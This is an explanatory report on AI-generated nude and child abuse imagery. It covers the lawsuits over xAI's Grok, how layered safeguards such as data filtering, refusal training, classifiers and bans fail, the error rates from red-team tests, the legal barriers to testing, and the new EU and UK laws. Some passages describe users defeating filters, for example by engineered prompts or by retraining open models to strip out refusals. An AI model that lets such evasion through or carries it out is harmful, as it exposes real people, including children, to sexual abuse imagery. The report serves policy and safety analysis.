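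Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, an order against further violations and the surrender of any profits from them. At that rate, 1,000 violations would cost $2.5 million and a million would cost $2.5 billion, so how the court counts violations could matter more than the rate. The state has left the number to be decided at trial. Oregon is seeking similar remedies. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, alleges that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, knowingly designed the product without obviously necessary safeguards (Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*).

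Baltimore had already sued xAI, X and SpaceX on similar grounds in March, according to Particle's *Dutch Court Orders Grok to Halt Nonconsensual Nude Images*.

California has been investigating xAI since January but had not sued by the time Virginia and Oregon did. On 16 January its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and gave it five days to confirm what it was doing. The demands, set out in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), cover both theories. Bonta told xAI to stop creating sexual images of minors and of people who had not consented, and to stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" their creation. The letter cites California's child-pornography and unfair-competition laws, but it is not a court order. A month later Bonta said the investigation was continuing, according to Reuters'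 *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

### Amsterdam orders xAI to prevent the images

Offlimits, a Dutch non-profit that combats online sexual abuse, took xAI and two X companies to court in February. According to the Cyprus Mail (2026), xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not be penalised for what malicious users did. In its *Interim Judgement* (2026), the Amsterdam District Court held that it could still issue an order. It reasoned that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the appropriate party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them alongside the users.

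The judge also found xAI's account of its safeguards inconsistent. The company said its safeguards made it impossible to generate CSAM, but also that no safeguard could be guaranteed to work every time. On 9 March, Offlimits used Grok to make a video of a real man undressing, without any check on whether he had consented. xAI's lawyers had just written to Offlimits denying that Grok could produce non-consensual intimate imagery.

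The evidence about children was less clear. Offlimits had generated sexualised images of an invented girl whose age it put at about 14, but the judge could not establish that she looked like a minor and left the images' legal status open. xAI acknowledged that it had not tested requests specifying a child's age, because the law prohibits this. The judge pointed out that without such tests, the company had no good basis for its categorical claim.

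The order prohibits xAI from undressing people who live in the Netherlands in images without their consent, and from producing or distributing material there that Dutch law treats as child pornography. The second ban applies even if the child is invented. The judge also barred the X companies from offering Grok on X while it breached the order, but for the American X company, this ban covers only images of people living in the Netherlands. Each of the three defendants risks a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

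The judge needed only reasonable doubt about xAI's safeguards to grant the order. Offlimits raised that doubt with the video and images it made on 9 March, and xAI's inconsistent statements added to it. A victim who wants compensation would have to prove more, including that xAI was at fault for a particular image. The ruling has no direct force outside the Netherlands, but it gives other courts an example of ordering prevention before settling liability.

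### Asato's claim in London

Jess Asato, a Labour MP, is asking the High Court in London to hold xAI liable for sexualised images that Grok users made of her. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, the case tests whether the developer is responsible for what users generate. xAI denies the claims and argues that obviously fictitious AI content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy.

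Asato is an adult, but a ruling on that argument could affect children too. If the court accepts it, a girl in an obviously fake picture may also be unable to sue for breach of privacy. Such a ruling would not make the picture lawful, because English criminal law covers indecent pseudo-photographs of children. The argument is weaker when an image looks real.

### xAI sues its own users

On 14 July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas, alleging that he engineered prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. Police had arrested him on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Maruf reports for CNN that xAI accuses him of turning non-sexual photographs into explicit ones without the subjects' knowledge or consent. The company wants damages and a permanent injunction. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the case is understood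 to be the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output.

xAI also wants him to cover its costs if his alleged victims sue the company, under an indemnity clause in its terms of service, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* explains. It has since made similar claims against an Arkansas photographer, who denies more than 100 criminal charges, and a Pennsylvania man. Brewer (2026), in *SpaceXAI Says Alleged Grok Child Porn Maker Must Indemnify It*, covers the Pennsylvania case.

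There is a reasonable case for making these men pay. If xAI's allegations are true, they broke an agreement, deliberately got around the company's safeguards, harmed real children and exposed xAI to lawsuits. According to Vesti.bg's *xAI на Мъск съди потребители заради дийпфейкове, генерирани с Grok*, xAI says in court documents that it sent nearly 74,000 reports to NCMEC in 2026 and that these led to more than 240 arrests. A company that reports offenders on that scale can fairly argue that it does not welcome them as customers. It could also argue that no image generator would be viable if its developer had to pay for every crime by a determined user.

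But an indemnity clause only decides how xAI and the user divide the costs. It does not bind a child in a photograph, who never agreed to it. If xAI lost to the photographer's alleged victims, it would have to pay them and then try to recover the money from him. By asking for an indemnity, xAI is preparing for the possibility that courts will hold it liable, so winning every claim against its users would not establish that it bears no responsibility.

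xAI must also show that users accepted its terms. In August, in an unrelated privacy case, a federal judge in San José held that Grok's sign-up page and chat screen had not given a user clear enough notice to form a contract, according to PPC Land. X's terms have done better. xAI points to three judges in the same district who enforced the clause that sends lawsuits to Texas.

The company is relying on that clause against someone who says she is a victim, rather than a person accused of making the images. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York in January, alleging that Grok had altered photographs of her, including some from childhood, to show her naked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). UNB reports that xAI countersued in Texas the same day, claiming that she had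 agreed to sue only there. Clough's *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit* (2026) reports that a Texas judge refused to dismiss the countersuit on 20 October. A month later, St. Clair was still arguing that she had never signed the contract, according to Brewer's *Ashley St. Clair Says Summary Judgment Improper In XAI Suit* (2026).

### Evidence that could decide between the theories

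xAI's request logs are probably the most important evidence. If the people who made the images in these cases had to try many times and disguise what they wanted, the company's account of determined offenders would be much stronger. If Grok complied with plain requests, as it did for the Reuters reporters, it would be hard to say that users had defeated its safeguards. The logs should also show how long someone could keep altering the same child's photograph before xAI noticed.

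Records of internal tests could show what xAI knew before it opened image editing to everyone on X. Despite the legal limits on testing for CSAM, xAI could have used photographs of consenting adults to check whether Grok would undress people. Vergnolle found that X's annual risk reports never assessed Grok, which suggests that the companies may have done little such testing, but xAI could have tested Grok without mentioning it in X's reports. If xAI's tests revealed the problem, the plaintiffs will want to know who decided to launch the feature anyway.

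Staff numbers are useful only if they cover everyone at xAI and X who worked on image abuse, not just xAI's small AI safety team. A court would also need to know what managers did when safety staff warned them about the tools.

How xAI compares with its rivals depends on when they fixed their own tools. Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* reports the March plaintiffs' claim that xAI, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had no safeguards against using photographs of real children to make abuse imagery. By early 2026, ChatGPT and Gemini were refusing requests that Grok accepted. But NPR reports that Google and OpenAI also updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. If those companies fixed the problem before xAI's December launch, the plaintiffs would have strong evidence that a safer design was available. If they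 fixed it only after the Grok scandal, xAI could argue that it had met the standard of the time, though it would still have to explain why it let Grok post the results publicly.

Virginia and Oregon have so far relied heavily on news reports. They and the other American plaintiffs can obtain xAI's internal records through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. However, a ruling for xAI on Section 230 could end some of the claims before then.

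## Why did the prohibitions fail to stop the images?

The prohibitions failed for different reasons in each of the three kinds of breach. Developers of open models released safeguards that users could remove, and most nudify operators had no reason to install any. xAI ran Grok on its own computers and could have checked every request and every picture, but its safeguards let through requests written in ordinary language.

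Even a company that uses every available safeguard can't guarantee that its image generator will never produce abuse imagery. Safeguards make errors, and in most countries it is illegal for a company to generate abuse imagery to look for those errors.

### How a rule becomes a safeguard

Suppose a user uploads a girl's selfie to a chatbot and asks to see her in a bikini. The provider's policy forbids the result, but the policy has no effect unless engineers have built it into the product. They can do this at several points, some long before the user types anything.

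Developers can start by removing abuse images from the training data. Hash matching finds known images, and classifiers, which are models that label content as allowed or forbidden, find some of the unknown ones. Developers can also leave out adult sexual content or pictures of children.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested what happens when developers try to remove images of children from training data. They compared more than 20 automated methods for finding children in captioned images, and the best found 94% of them. In a dataset with 50 million pictures of children, that method would miss 3 million.

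The researchers then trained models on filtered and unfiltered data and asked them for pictures of a child wearing glasses, a lawful stand-in for abuse imagery. Filtering made such pictures harder to produce, but at most 12 attempts were enough to get one with high probability. The children in these pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Filtering also harmed lawful uses, because the filtered models were worse at drawing playgrounds and young women. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to models that a company keeps on its own servers and none to open-weight models, which users can retrain.

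Developers can also train the model to refuse forbidden requests or answer them with a harmless picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the product's safety document, reports that before any filter removed pictures, the ordinary image mode generated a forbidden picture 22.0% of the time when given prompts written to break the rules. A mode that reasons before drawing did so 6.7% of the time. Training a model to refuse can fail when the model misreads a request, and users can undo it by training an open-weight model further.

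In a hosted product, a classifier can also check the request before the model generates an image. This works best when the wording makes the purpose clear. A request to change someone's clothes may look harmless without the photograph, so OpenAI's newer image tool analyses the request and photograph together, according to the company's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*.

Another classifier can check the uploaded photograph and the finished picture, as a last chance to stop the bikini edit before the user receives it. The classifier may detect nudity, but a picture of a teenager in a bikini could also be an ordinary holiday photograph. The system has to compare the result with the original or consider the request to detect that someone has sexualised a selfie.

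Hash matching misses both the selfie and the bikini edit because neither is on a list of known abuse images. After a hotline has assessed the edit, platforms can use hash matching to stop people from sharing it again.

Account bans and reports to NCMEC come after an attempt, so neither can undo an image the user has already received, though a report may lead the police to the user and to other victims. Bans also limit how many times a person can try. According to Creţu and colleagues, if each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, a user who loses the account after three attempts has about a 3% chance of success, while a user who can make 100 attempts has a 63% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and a banned user may open another account, but a provider that never closes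 accounts relies far more on its classifiers than one that does.

### Where the layers were missing or weak

| Layer | Retrained open models | Nudify apps | Grok on X, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Weak in early models; further training can undo it | Reversed: San Francisco says operators trained models on pornography and CSAM | Unclear; xAI allowed adult sexual content |
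| Training the model to refuse | Removable | Usually absent | Weak; Grok complied with simple requests |
| Classifier on the request | Removable | Usually absent or weak | Weak or absent |
| Classifier on the image | Removable | Usually absent or weak | Weak or absent |
| Hash matching | Absent in private use | Cannot recognise a school photograph or a new fake | X used it, but it did not catch new edits |
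| Account bans | No account to close | Operators earn money from the users | X's rules provided for them, but the image was already public |
| Reports to NCMEC | No company sees the image | Unlikely to come from the operator | xAI filed reports, but most gave too little information to locate the offence |

The entries for Grok are partly inferences from the pictures that users and testers obtained. Those pictures don't show whether a check was missing or worked badly, and xAI's internal records may show that some layers stopped many other requests. Safeguards also vary among nudify services. In the audit of 155 face-swap services, about 30% had some kind of safeguard that led to refusals, so operators can add one if they want to.

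Better classifiers could have prevented many of Grok's public edits, but they would have changed little for the open models, because the user controls the computer those models run on.

### Why 99% is a long way from zero

A hypothetical service receives 5 million image requests, 100,000 of them forbidden. Its classifier misses 1% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones.

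| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 100,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| Lawful | 4,900,000 | 49,000 | 4,851,000 |

The classifier is 99% accurate, yet it lets through 1,000 forbidden images. It also blocks 49,000 lawful requests, a third of everything it blocks. Accuracy is a poor measure here because 98% of requests are lawful, so a classifier that approved every request would be 98% accurate.

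The problem is worse when forbidden requests are rarer. If only 5,000 of the 5 million requests were forbidden, the same classifier would miss 50 and wrongly block 49,950 lawful ones. About ten of every eleven requests it blocked would be lawful. A provider that banned and reported every user it blocked would therefore accuse tens of thousands of innocent people and flood NCMEC with useless reports. This is one reason to have people review the serious cases, as OpenAI says it does in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

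Classifiers usually produce a score, and the provider decides how high it must be before the system blocks a request. A stricter setting misses fewer prohibited requests but blocks more legitimate ones, and only blocking every request guarantees that none are missed. Providers can choose different settings for different subjects. OpenAI applied stricter ones to content involving minors when it launched its video tool Sora 2, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*.

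A second classifier helps. If it also missed 1% and its errors were unrelated to the first's, only 10 of the 1,000 images would remain. In practice, images that get past one check are more likely to get past the next. OpenAI's April 2026 figures for the ordinary mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 provide an example. Testers obtained 685 forbidden images across all subjects, including violence. The prompt check would have caught 77.2% of them and the image check 87.3%. If the errors were unrelated, the two checks together would have missed about 20 images, but they missed 27, or 3.9%.

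Even a test with no failures does not prove that a system never fails. In OpenAI's tests of the newer Images 2.5, the extremism category has a failure rate of 0.00%, but the percentages for that category are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts. With so few prompts, a system that fails 7% of the time would still show no failures in about one test in twenty. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million attempts, a tester would need about 3 million attempts without a failure, and the result would cover only the kinds of request the tester had thought of.

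### Judging age from a photograph

A rule about minors applies to anyone under eighteen, but a photograph does not show a person's date of birth. People of the same age can look years apart, and make-up, lighting or low resolution can make age even harder to judge.

Suppose software estimates ages with no consistent bias, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If the provider treats everyone with an estimated age of 18 or over as an adult, about a quarter of 16-year-olds will pass. To reduce this to 1%, the provider would have to raise the cut-off to 23. It would then treat half of all 23-year-olds and three quarters of 21-year-olds as minors. Better software would make smaller errors, but some 17-year-olds would always look like adults.

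For edits of real people, a provider can avoid most of this problem by refusing to sexualise anyone's photograph. The rule then protects the 17-year-old even if the software classifies her as an adult. X's block in January took this approach, and Sora 2 launched with restrictions on uploading images that contained a photorealistic person. Such a rule also stops adults from making sexual edits of themselves, unless the provider can reliably check identity and consent, but that seems a small loss compared with the harm to children whose age the software misjudges. A provider that allows sexual images of invented adults still has to judge how old they look, because invented people have no true age.

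### How far providers can be compared

The Reuters test is the closest thing to a comparison between providers. In it, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the kind of request that Grok usually accepted. The photographs showed adults, but the result is still strong evidence that the other companies' safeguards worked against ordinary requests in early 2026.

OpenAI's own tests use harder prompts. The more capable of its two Images 2.5 models would have shown users a forbidden picture for 1.09% of those prompts. In the sexual category, the rate was 0.52%, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. Those two rates fit a test of 193 prompts in which the new model failed once and the old one failed four times. OpenAI reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

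The 0.52% can't be compared directly with Grok's 82% in the first Reuters round, because the testers used different requests and judged the results differently. Even OpenAI's figures for one product depend on the test. OpenAI put the overall failure rate of Images 2.0 at 0.9% in April and at 1.64% when it later used the model as a baseline for Images 2.5.

Neither document gives a separate result for minors. OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, and these could be much stricter than the published tests. Kale and colleagues write that developers typically disclose only high-level descriptions of their safety mechanisms. To rank providers fairly on child safety, the same outsiders would need to run the same lawful test on each company's current product.

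### Testing for images that nobody may make

Companies usually test a safeguard by having people or software try thousands of forbidden requests, then use the ones that succeed to train better classifiers. For most dangerous content, the results can stay safely inside the company. With CSAM, a successful test creates an illegal image, and looking at such images can traumatise the testers.

In July 2026, Kale and colleagues, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, described what different organizations may do with child sexual abuse material, mainly under US law. AI developers can get hashes of known images but, with some narrow exceptions, can't possess the images or train on them. Hotlines such as NCMEC may hold the material and use it to train detection tools, but they can't generate more of it to test a model. Only law enforcement can do that, and police forces may lack the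 money or expertise.

The developers who know most about a model therefore cannot test it directly. According to the same paper, some test stand-ins and others avoid such tests. xAI told the Amsterdam court that the law had kept it from testing requests that specified a child's age.

Kale and colleagues argue that preventing AI-generated CSAM requires new approaches to AI safety, because existing methods assume that developers can access the relevant data and test freely. They list 15 open problems. For example, developers don't know whether removing 99.9% of the abuse images from a training set would stop a model from learning to make them. Developers also lack a reliable way to let users retrain a model for ordinary purposes but not for abuse. When a company finds CSAM in the data after training, the surest remedy is to train the model again without it, which can be too expensive. Cheaper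 methods of making a model "unlearn" the material aren't guaranteed to work.

The paper proposes giving vetted institutions a secure, limited way to test models. It also calls on developers to work with hotlines and share information about how offenders misuse their products. It calls on legislators to make companies disclose whether they checked their training data for CSAM.

Kale and colleagues discuss the objection that child safety needs more consistent use of existing methods, not new ones. They answer that the legal limits make some of those methods unusable. The Grok case supports the objection, because competitors refused similar requests with existing techniques and xAI could have run lawful tests with photographs of consenting adults. Their argument is much stronger for open models, where no known safeguard reliably survives retraining. They rank that problem among the most pressing,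 since most AI-generated abuse material and most models built to make it come from open-source systems. Their paper covers only images and has a mainly American perspective, so some of the legal obstacles may differ elsewhere.

### What testers use instead

The lawful substitutes all involve some guesswork. A tester can check separately whether a model draws children and whether it draws nude adults. If it does both, it may be able to combine them. To test this kind of combination, Kale and colleagues trained models on pictures of blonde people and people wearing glasses, but included no blonde people with glasses. Given enough training examples, the models could still draw a blonde person with glasses.

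Mai and colleagues, in their November 2026 paper on open problems, ask when a result like this carries over to abuse imagery. A model may represent the real material differently from the substitute, and offenders may alter models in ways a lawful experiment doesn't reproduce. Glasses are a small addition to a face, so an experiment with them could exaggerate how easily a model combines children with sexual content. It could also understate the risk, because offenders may put in far more effort than a research team does. Mai and colleagues want authorised organisations to repeat some of these experiments on real material to find out which substitutes can be trusted.

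Another approach is to examine a model without generating any images. In one method, researchers feed random noise through a model fitted with a retrained add-on file and record its internal activity. A classifier then uses the pattern to judge whether somebody has specialised the file for CSAM. A website that hosts models could scan every upload this way without exposing its staff to abuse images. So far the work has concentrated on add-on files, and researchers don't yet know how well it would withstand deliberate evasion. The method also detects only a type of content, so it would not identify which child a model depicts.

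Investigators might instead want to know whether a particular abuse image was in a model's training data. Tests for this work best on small add-ons trained on few pictures, and offenders often make their add-ons this way. But investigators have to know which image to look for, and the false positive rates of existing tests aren't consistently low enough for legal evidence.

Mai and colleagues also examine whether a model could count as an illegal image. Official guidance in both Britain and the United States treats data that someone can convert into an image as equivalent to the image. That rule is easy to apply to a compressed file, which always unpacks to the same picture. A model, however, stores patterns from its training and usually can't reproduce individual examples. In one experiment they cite, researchers recovered only 109 near-copies from the 350,000 training images that were duplicated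 most often. That makes it hard to treat every model trained on abuse images as a store of those images, though small add-ons to models might be different.

The paper is a research agenda, so it offers few finished tools. It compares only two legal systems and proposes no changes to the law.

### Britain's authorised testers

Britain has gone further than the United States, which has no comparable exemption for testing. In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office explained that companies testing whether an AI model could produce CSAM were breaking the law or running a serious legal risk, so they couldn't properly verify that their safeguards worked. IWF (2025) welcomed the planned exemption, noting that a tester could commit an offence by inadvertently creating criminal imagery.

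Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the Secretary of State create a legal defence for authorised testers. These testers may investigate whether someone has built or adapted a tool to make prohibited material, or test whether an ordinary tool could be used to make it. The defence can cover making and possessing indecent images of children, as well as offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. Ministers could authorise organisations including AI developers and charities such as the IWF, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

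Ministers can attach conditions to each authorisation and suspend or withdraw it. They can charge fees to recover costs, and can make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations that create the defence, but not the choice of individual testers. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is helping to design the conditions. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes three aims for the conditions: keeping the material from leaking, limiting what testers may do, and protecting the testers' wellbeing.

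The power to make these regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but the defence was not yet in operation when Mai and three colleagues wrote in November. Three of the four work at AISI, so they are well placed to know. Until the defence is in operation, a British company that generates CSAM as a test has no protection under section 111.

The scheme permits tests but doesn't require them. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, supported the plan but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery*. Voluntary testing is a serious weakness because the companies that volunteer will probably be those that already take the problem seriously. A British defence also can't protect a company from prosecution under American law, so US developers may have to have the work done in Britain. A test also covers only the model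 as it was on that day. AISI warns that checks on a base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that people run at home.

The tests could still be valuable for hosted products. An authorised tester could check whether a new image editor sexualises photographs of children before the public gets access, and whether a fix works. A regulator or court might also have, for the first time, direct evidence to compare with a company's assurances.

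### Protecting the photograph itself

Researchers have developed software meant to protect photographs if a company's safeguards fail. It makes tiny changes to a picture, ideally too small for people to notice, so that AI tools produce a poor result when they edit it. A parent could in principle use it on a child's photograph before posting it.

*BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid et al., 2026) tested four such methods against nudification. To avoid making fake nudes of real people, the researchers generated 648 pictures of clothed adults who do not exist, three for each combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four settings. For each person, they prepared 11 versions of the area that an editing tool might replace, such as the body alone or the body with its surroundings. They scored the edited pictures from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that their detection software found no nudity or exposed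 skin.

The methods did best when the protection covered exactly the area that the attacker later edited. For edits of the body, the average scores were:

| Photograph | Score |
|---|---|
| No protection | 0.489 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.328 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.420 |
| DiffVax | 0.641 |
| AdvPaint | 0.951 |

Two of the methods scored worse than no protection, though they made the person's face much harder for recognition software to match. DiffVax did somewhat better than no protection but left obvious noise in the picture. Only AdvPaint came close to preventing the nude images.

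A person posting a photograph can't know exactly which area somebody will edit. When the edited area differed from the expected one, AdvPaint's score fell to 0.739, then to 0.457 and 0.283 as the mismatch grew. Qiwei and colleagues call this a collapse, which is fair for the larger mismatches. At the smallest mismatch, though, an unprotected photograph scored only 0.146, so AdvPaint still offered considerable protection. The other methods offered much less.

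Earlier studies had made these methods look better partly because they often compared the edited versions of a protected and an unprotected photograph pixel by pixel, and counted a large difference as success. But two fake nudes can differ greatly in colour and background, so a large difference doesn't show that the protection prevented nudity. Across the new tests, two standard measures of pixel similarity had almost no correlation with whether it had (−0.16 and −0.18).

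The study used a single, fairly old editing model, the one for which researchers had developed the earlier defences, so its results may not apply to Grok or to current nudify apps. It also included no pictures of children. Better protection may be possible, and the researchers published their test set so that others can try to develop it. Even a perfect method would protect only the copies that somebody had treated before posting, not photographs already online or one that a classmate takes at school.

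## What do the new laws on generators and nudify tools change?

Sharing a fake nude of a classmate is already illegal in many countries, but it has been harder to hold the tool's supplier responsible. Ofcom fined a nudify company for missing age checks, not for the images, and San Francisco had to sue under a law against unfair business practices. Legislators have since begun to regulate the generators themselves. The European Union's ban, which started to apply on 2 December 2026, is the broadest because it can cover an ordinary chatbot with weak safeguards as well as a nudify site. Britain has created an offence for models made to produce CSAM. US federal law still deals mainly with images, though some states have gone further.

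### What the EU bans

The ban is part of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act. Its official number is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. It adds two entries to Article 5, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices:

- AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent.
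- AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 EU directive defines it. This includes wholly synthetic material.

A fake nude of a real girl can fall under both entries, but a picture of an invented child can fall only under the one on child abuse material.

A company may not put a system on the EU market if its intended purpose is to make such material. A system with an innocent purpose is also illegal if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The EU therefore does not stop developers from building models that can produce a fake nude, and a regulator must show more than that ability.

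For users, whether the ban applies depends on their purpose. A business breaks the ban if it uses a system in order to make the prohibited material, but not if it uses a poorly protected system for something lawful or gets a forbidden image by accident. Private individuals are mostly outside this part of the ban because the AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A pupil who uses a nudify tool on a classmate's photograph at home would be subject to criminal law rather than the AI Act.

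The ban also does not cover many of the pictures that caused the Grok scandal. The rule on consent covers pictures of exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, among other intimate parts, and excludes partly nude pictures that reveal none of these and show no sexual activity. The 2011 directive's definition of child abuse material requires sexually explicit conduct, or sexual organs shown for primarily sexual purposes. A girl's selfie edited to show her in a bikini would usually meet neither test, even though nearly every major provider's own rules forbid it. Most of the documented Grok images of minors on X were of this kind. Some showed transparent clothing or erotic poses and might be covered.

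### What counts as an adequate safeguard

The regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, list measures a provider could take, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and letting people report it. These are largely the safeguards that were missing or weak in the cases described above. The provider doesn't have to use every one, but its measures must suit the system, match the state of the art, and account for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

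It is less clear how well the safeguards must work. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, whereas the recitals also accept measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The hypothetical classifier in the previous section stopped 99% of forbidden requests but still let 1,000 images through. The provider could argue that the classifier sufficiently reduced the risk. A regulator could reply that letting through that many abuse images is not reliable prevention, particularly if competitors do better.

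Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them, so a company can't rely on the safeguards it had at launch if people have since found a way past them. This could matter in a case like Grok's, where users had complained publicly for months.

Providers of systems intended to make nude images of consenting people need a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person pictured. A checkbox where the uploader declares that everyone has agreed would hardly do this, since the person pictured may not know that the photograph has been uploaded.

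The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the two prohibitions to supplement its existing guidance on banned AI practices, according to Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026). Comments are open until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore had to comply with the rules before the Commission had settled how to interpret them. Providers with serious but imperfect safeguards have fair grounds to complain about this, unlike sites that market themselves as nudify tools.

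The regulation's ban on child abuse material does not apply where national law provides a defence, and the recitals mention testing whether a system complies. But the EU has not created such a defence, so developers who test their systems still depend on the law of the country where they work.

### Who enforces the ban

National authorities share supervision with the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both, as well as AI embedded in a very large online platform. Grok seems to qualify on both grounds. A national authority would normally supervise an independent nudify site that uses someone else's model.

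National authorities can ask the AI Office to act on a system it supervises, and the office then has four months to say whether it will. The office can demand information, inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines. For AI embedded in a large platform, however, it starts with the risk assessment that the platform must already produce under the Digital Services Act. X's three published reports contain no assessment of Grok, so this may be a poor starting point, although the office can still investigate separately.

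People and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the limit for large companies, so one with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. The AI Act applies the lower figure to small and medium-sized firms, so a nudify operator that took in €2 million a year would risk a fine of at most €140,000, which might not deter it if it expected to keep operating.

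Austria and two other member states still had no AI authority when the ban began, according to Krone's *KI-Deepfakes* (2026), although the AI Act has required every member state to have one since August 2025. The Commission could eventually take them to court. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months before the ban began.

### Nine of ten sites were still online

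On the day the ban took effect, Indicator and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation published a check of the ten nudify sites most visited from the EU. Nine were still online that afternoon. The one that was offline was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

The researchers tested the sites with a photorealistic picture of a person generated by AI, so they did not have to make a fake nude of anyone real. Die Grünen's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from the Austrian Green party, gives the results:

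| Finding | Sites out of ten |
|---|---|
| Refused the photograph | 0 |
| Started undressing the person without payment | 8 |
| Delivered a nude image free of charge | 5 |
| Mentioned consent only in their terms of use, mostly as a box to tick | 9 |
| Allowed users to log in with a Google account | 8 |
| Used Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites | 10 |
| Accepted Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut | At least 5 |

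Together, the ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, of which about 6.3 million came from the EU.

Green members of the European Parliament, who had campaigned for the ban, commissioned the research. They had an interest in showing that enforcement was lacking, but the test is simple and others could repeat it. The lack of safeguards matters more than the sites being online, because a site could in principle stay open lawfully if it reliably checked consent. The test does not show how the sites handle photographs of children.

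One day is also too short to judge whether a ban works, because regulators have to identify the operators, hear their side and sometimes seek help abroad. But the text had been final since July, and nine of the ten operators evidently did not expect to be punished straight away. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP who has been a target of fake nudes, compared the situation to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

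The Commission did send requests for information that day, under the Digital Services Act, to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had assessed the risks from nudify apps, including gender-based violence, and how they stopped users, including minors, from downloading illegal ones. tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* explains that such a request is not a finding of wrongdoing but can lead to an investigation and a fine. The Commission did not name the payment companies or Cloudflare among the recipients, although several of the sites would find it hard to do business without them.

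### Which British rules are in force

Britain has used criminal law, while the EU uses product regulation. In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to create, possess or distribute a "CSA image generator", meaning a program or service made with the intention of producing CSAM. The Act closes a gap that had let people legally possess models trained on images of named victims.

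YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), from a youth justice legal centre, describes the new offence as possession of models that "can create" CSAM. Mai and colleagues read it more narrowly, stressing that the offence depends on intention rather than capability. Their reading makes better sense of the law because many ordinary open models can produce such images with some effort, and a test of capability alone could criminalise people who downloaded one to draw landscapes.

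The same Act creates an offence for tools that make intimate images of adults without consent. The Serious Crime Act 2015 already covers possession of guides to making CSAM, including with AI. No equivalent offence covers guides to making fake nudes of adults.

Several other measures were still plans or had only recently been announced:

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Offence covering models made for CSAM | Due to start on 29 June 2026; treated as existing law by Mai and colleagues in November |
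| Offence covering nudify tools | Enacted; start not confirmed |
| Online Safety Act extended to all AI chatbots | Planned; no start confirmed |
| Blocking of sites outside the Act's reach | Planned |
| Ofcom's measures against intimate images and deepfakes | Deadline due within weeks of 9 September |
| Ofcom's stronger CSAM rules | Announced on 16 November; start not confirmed |

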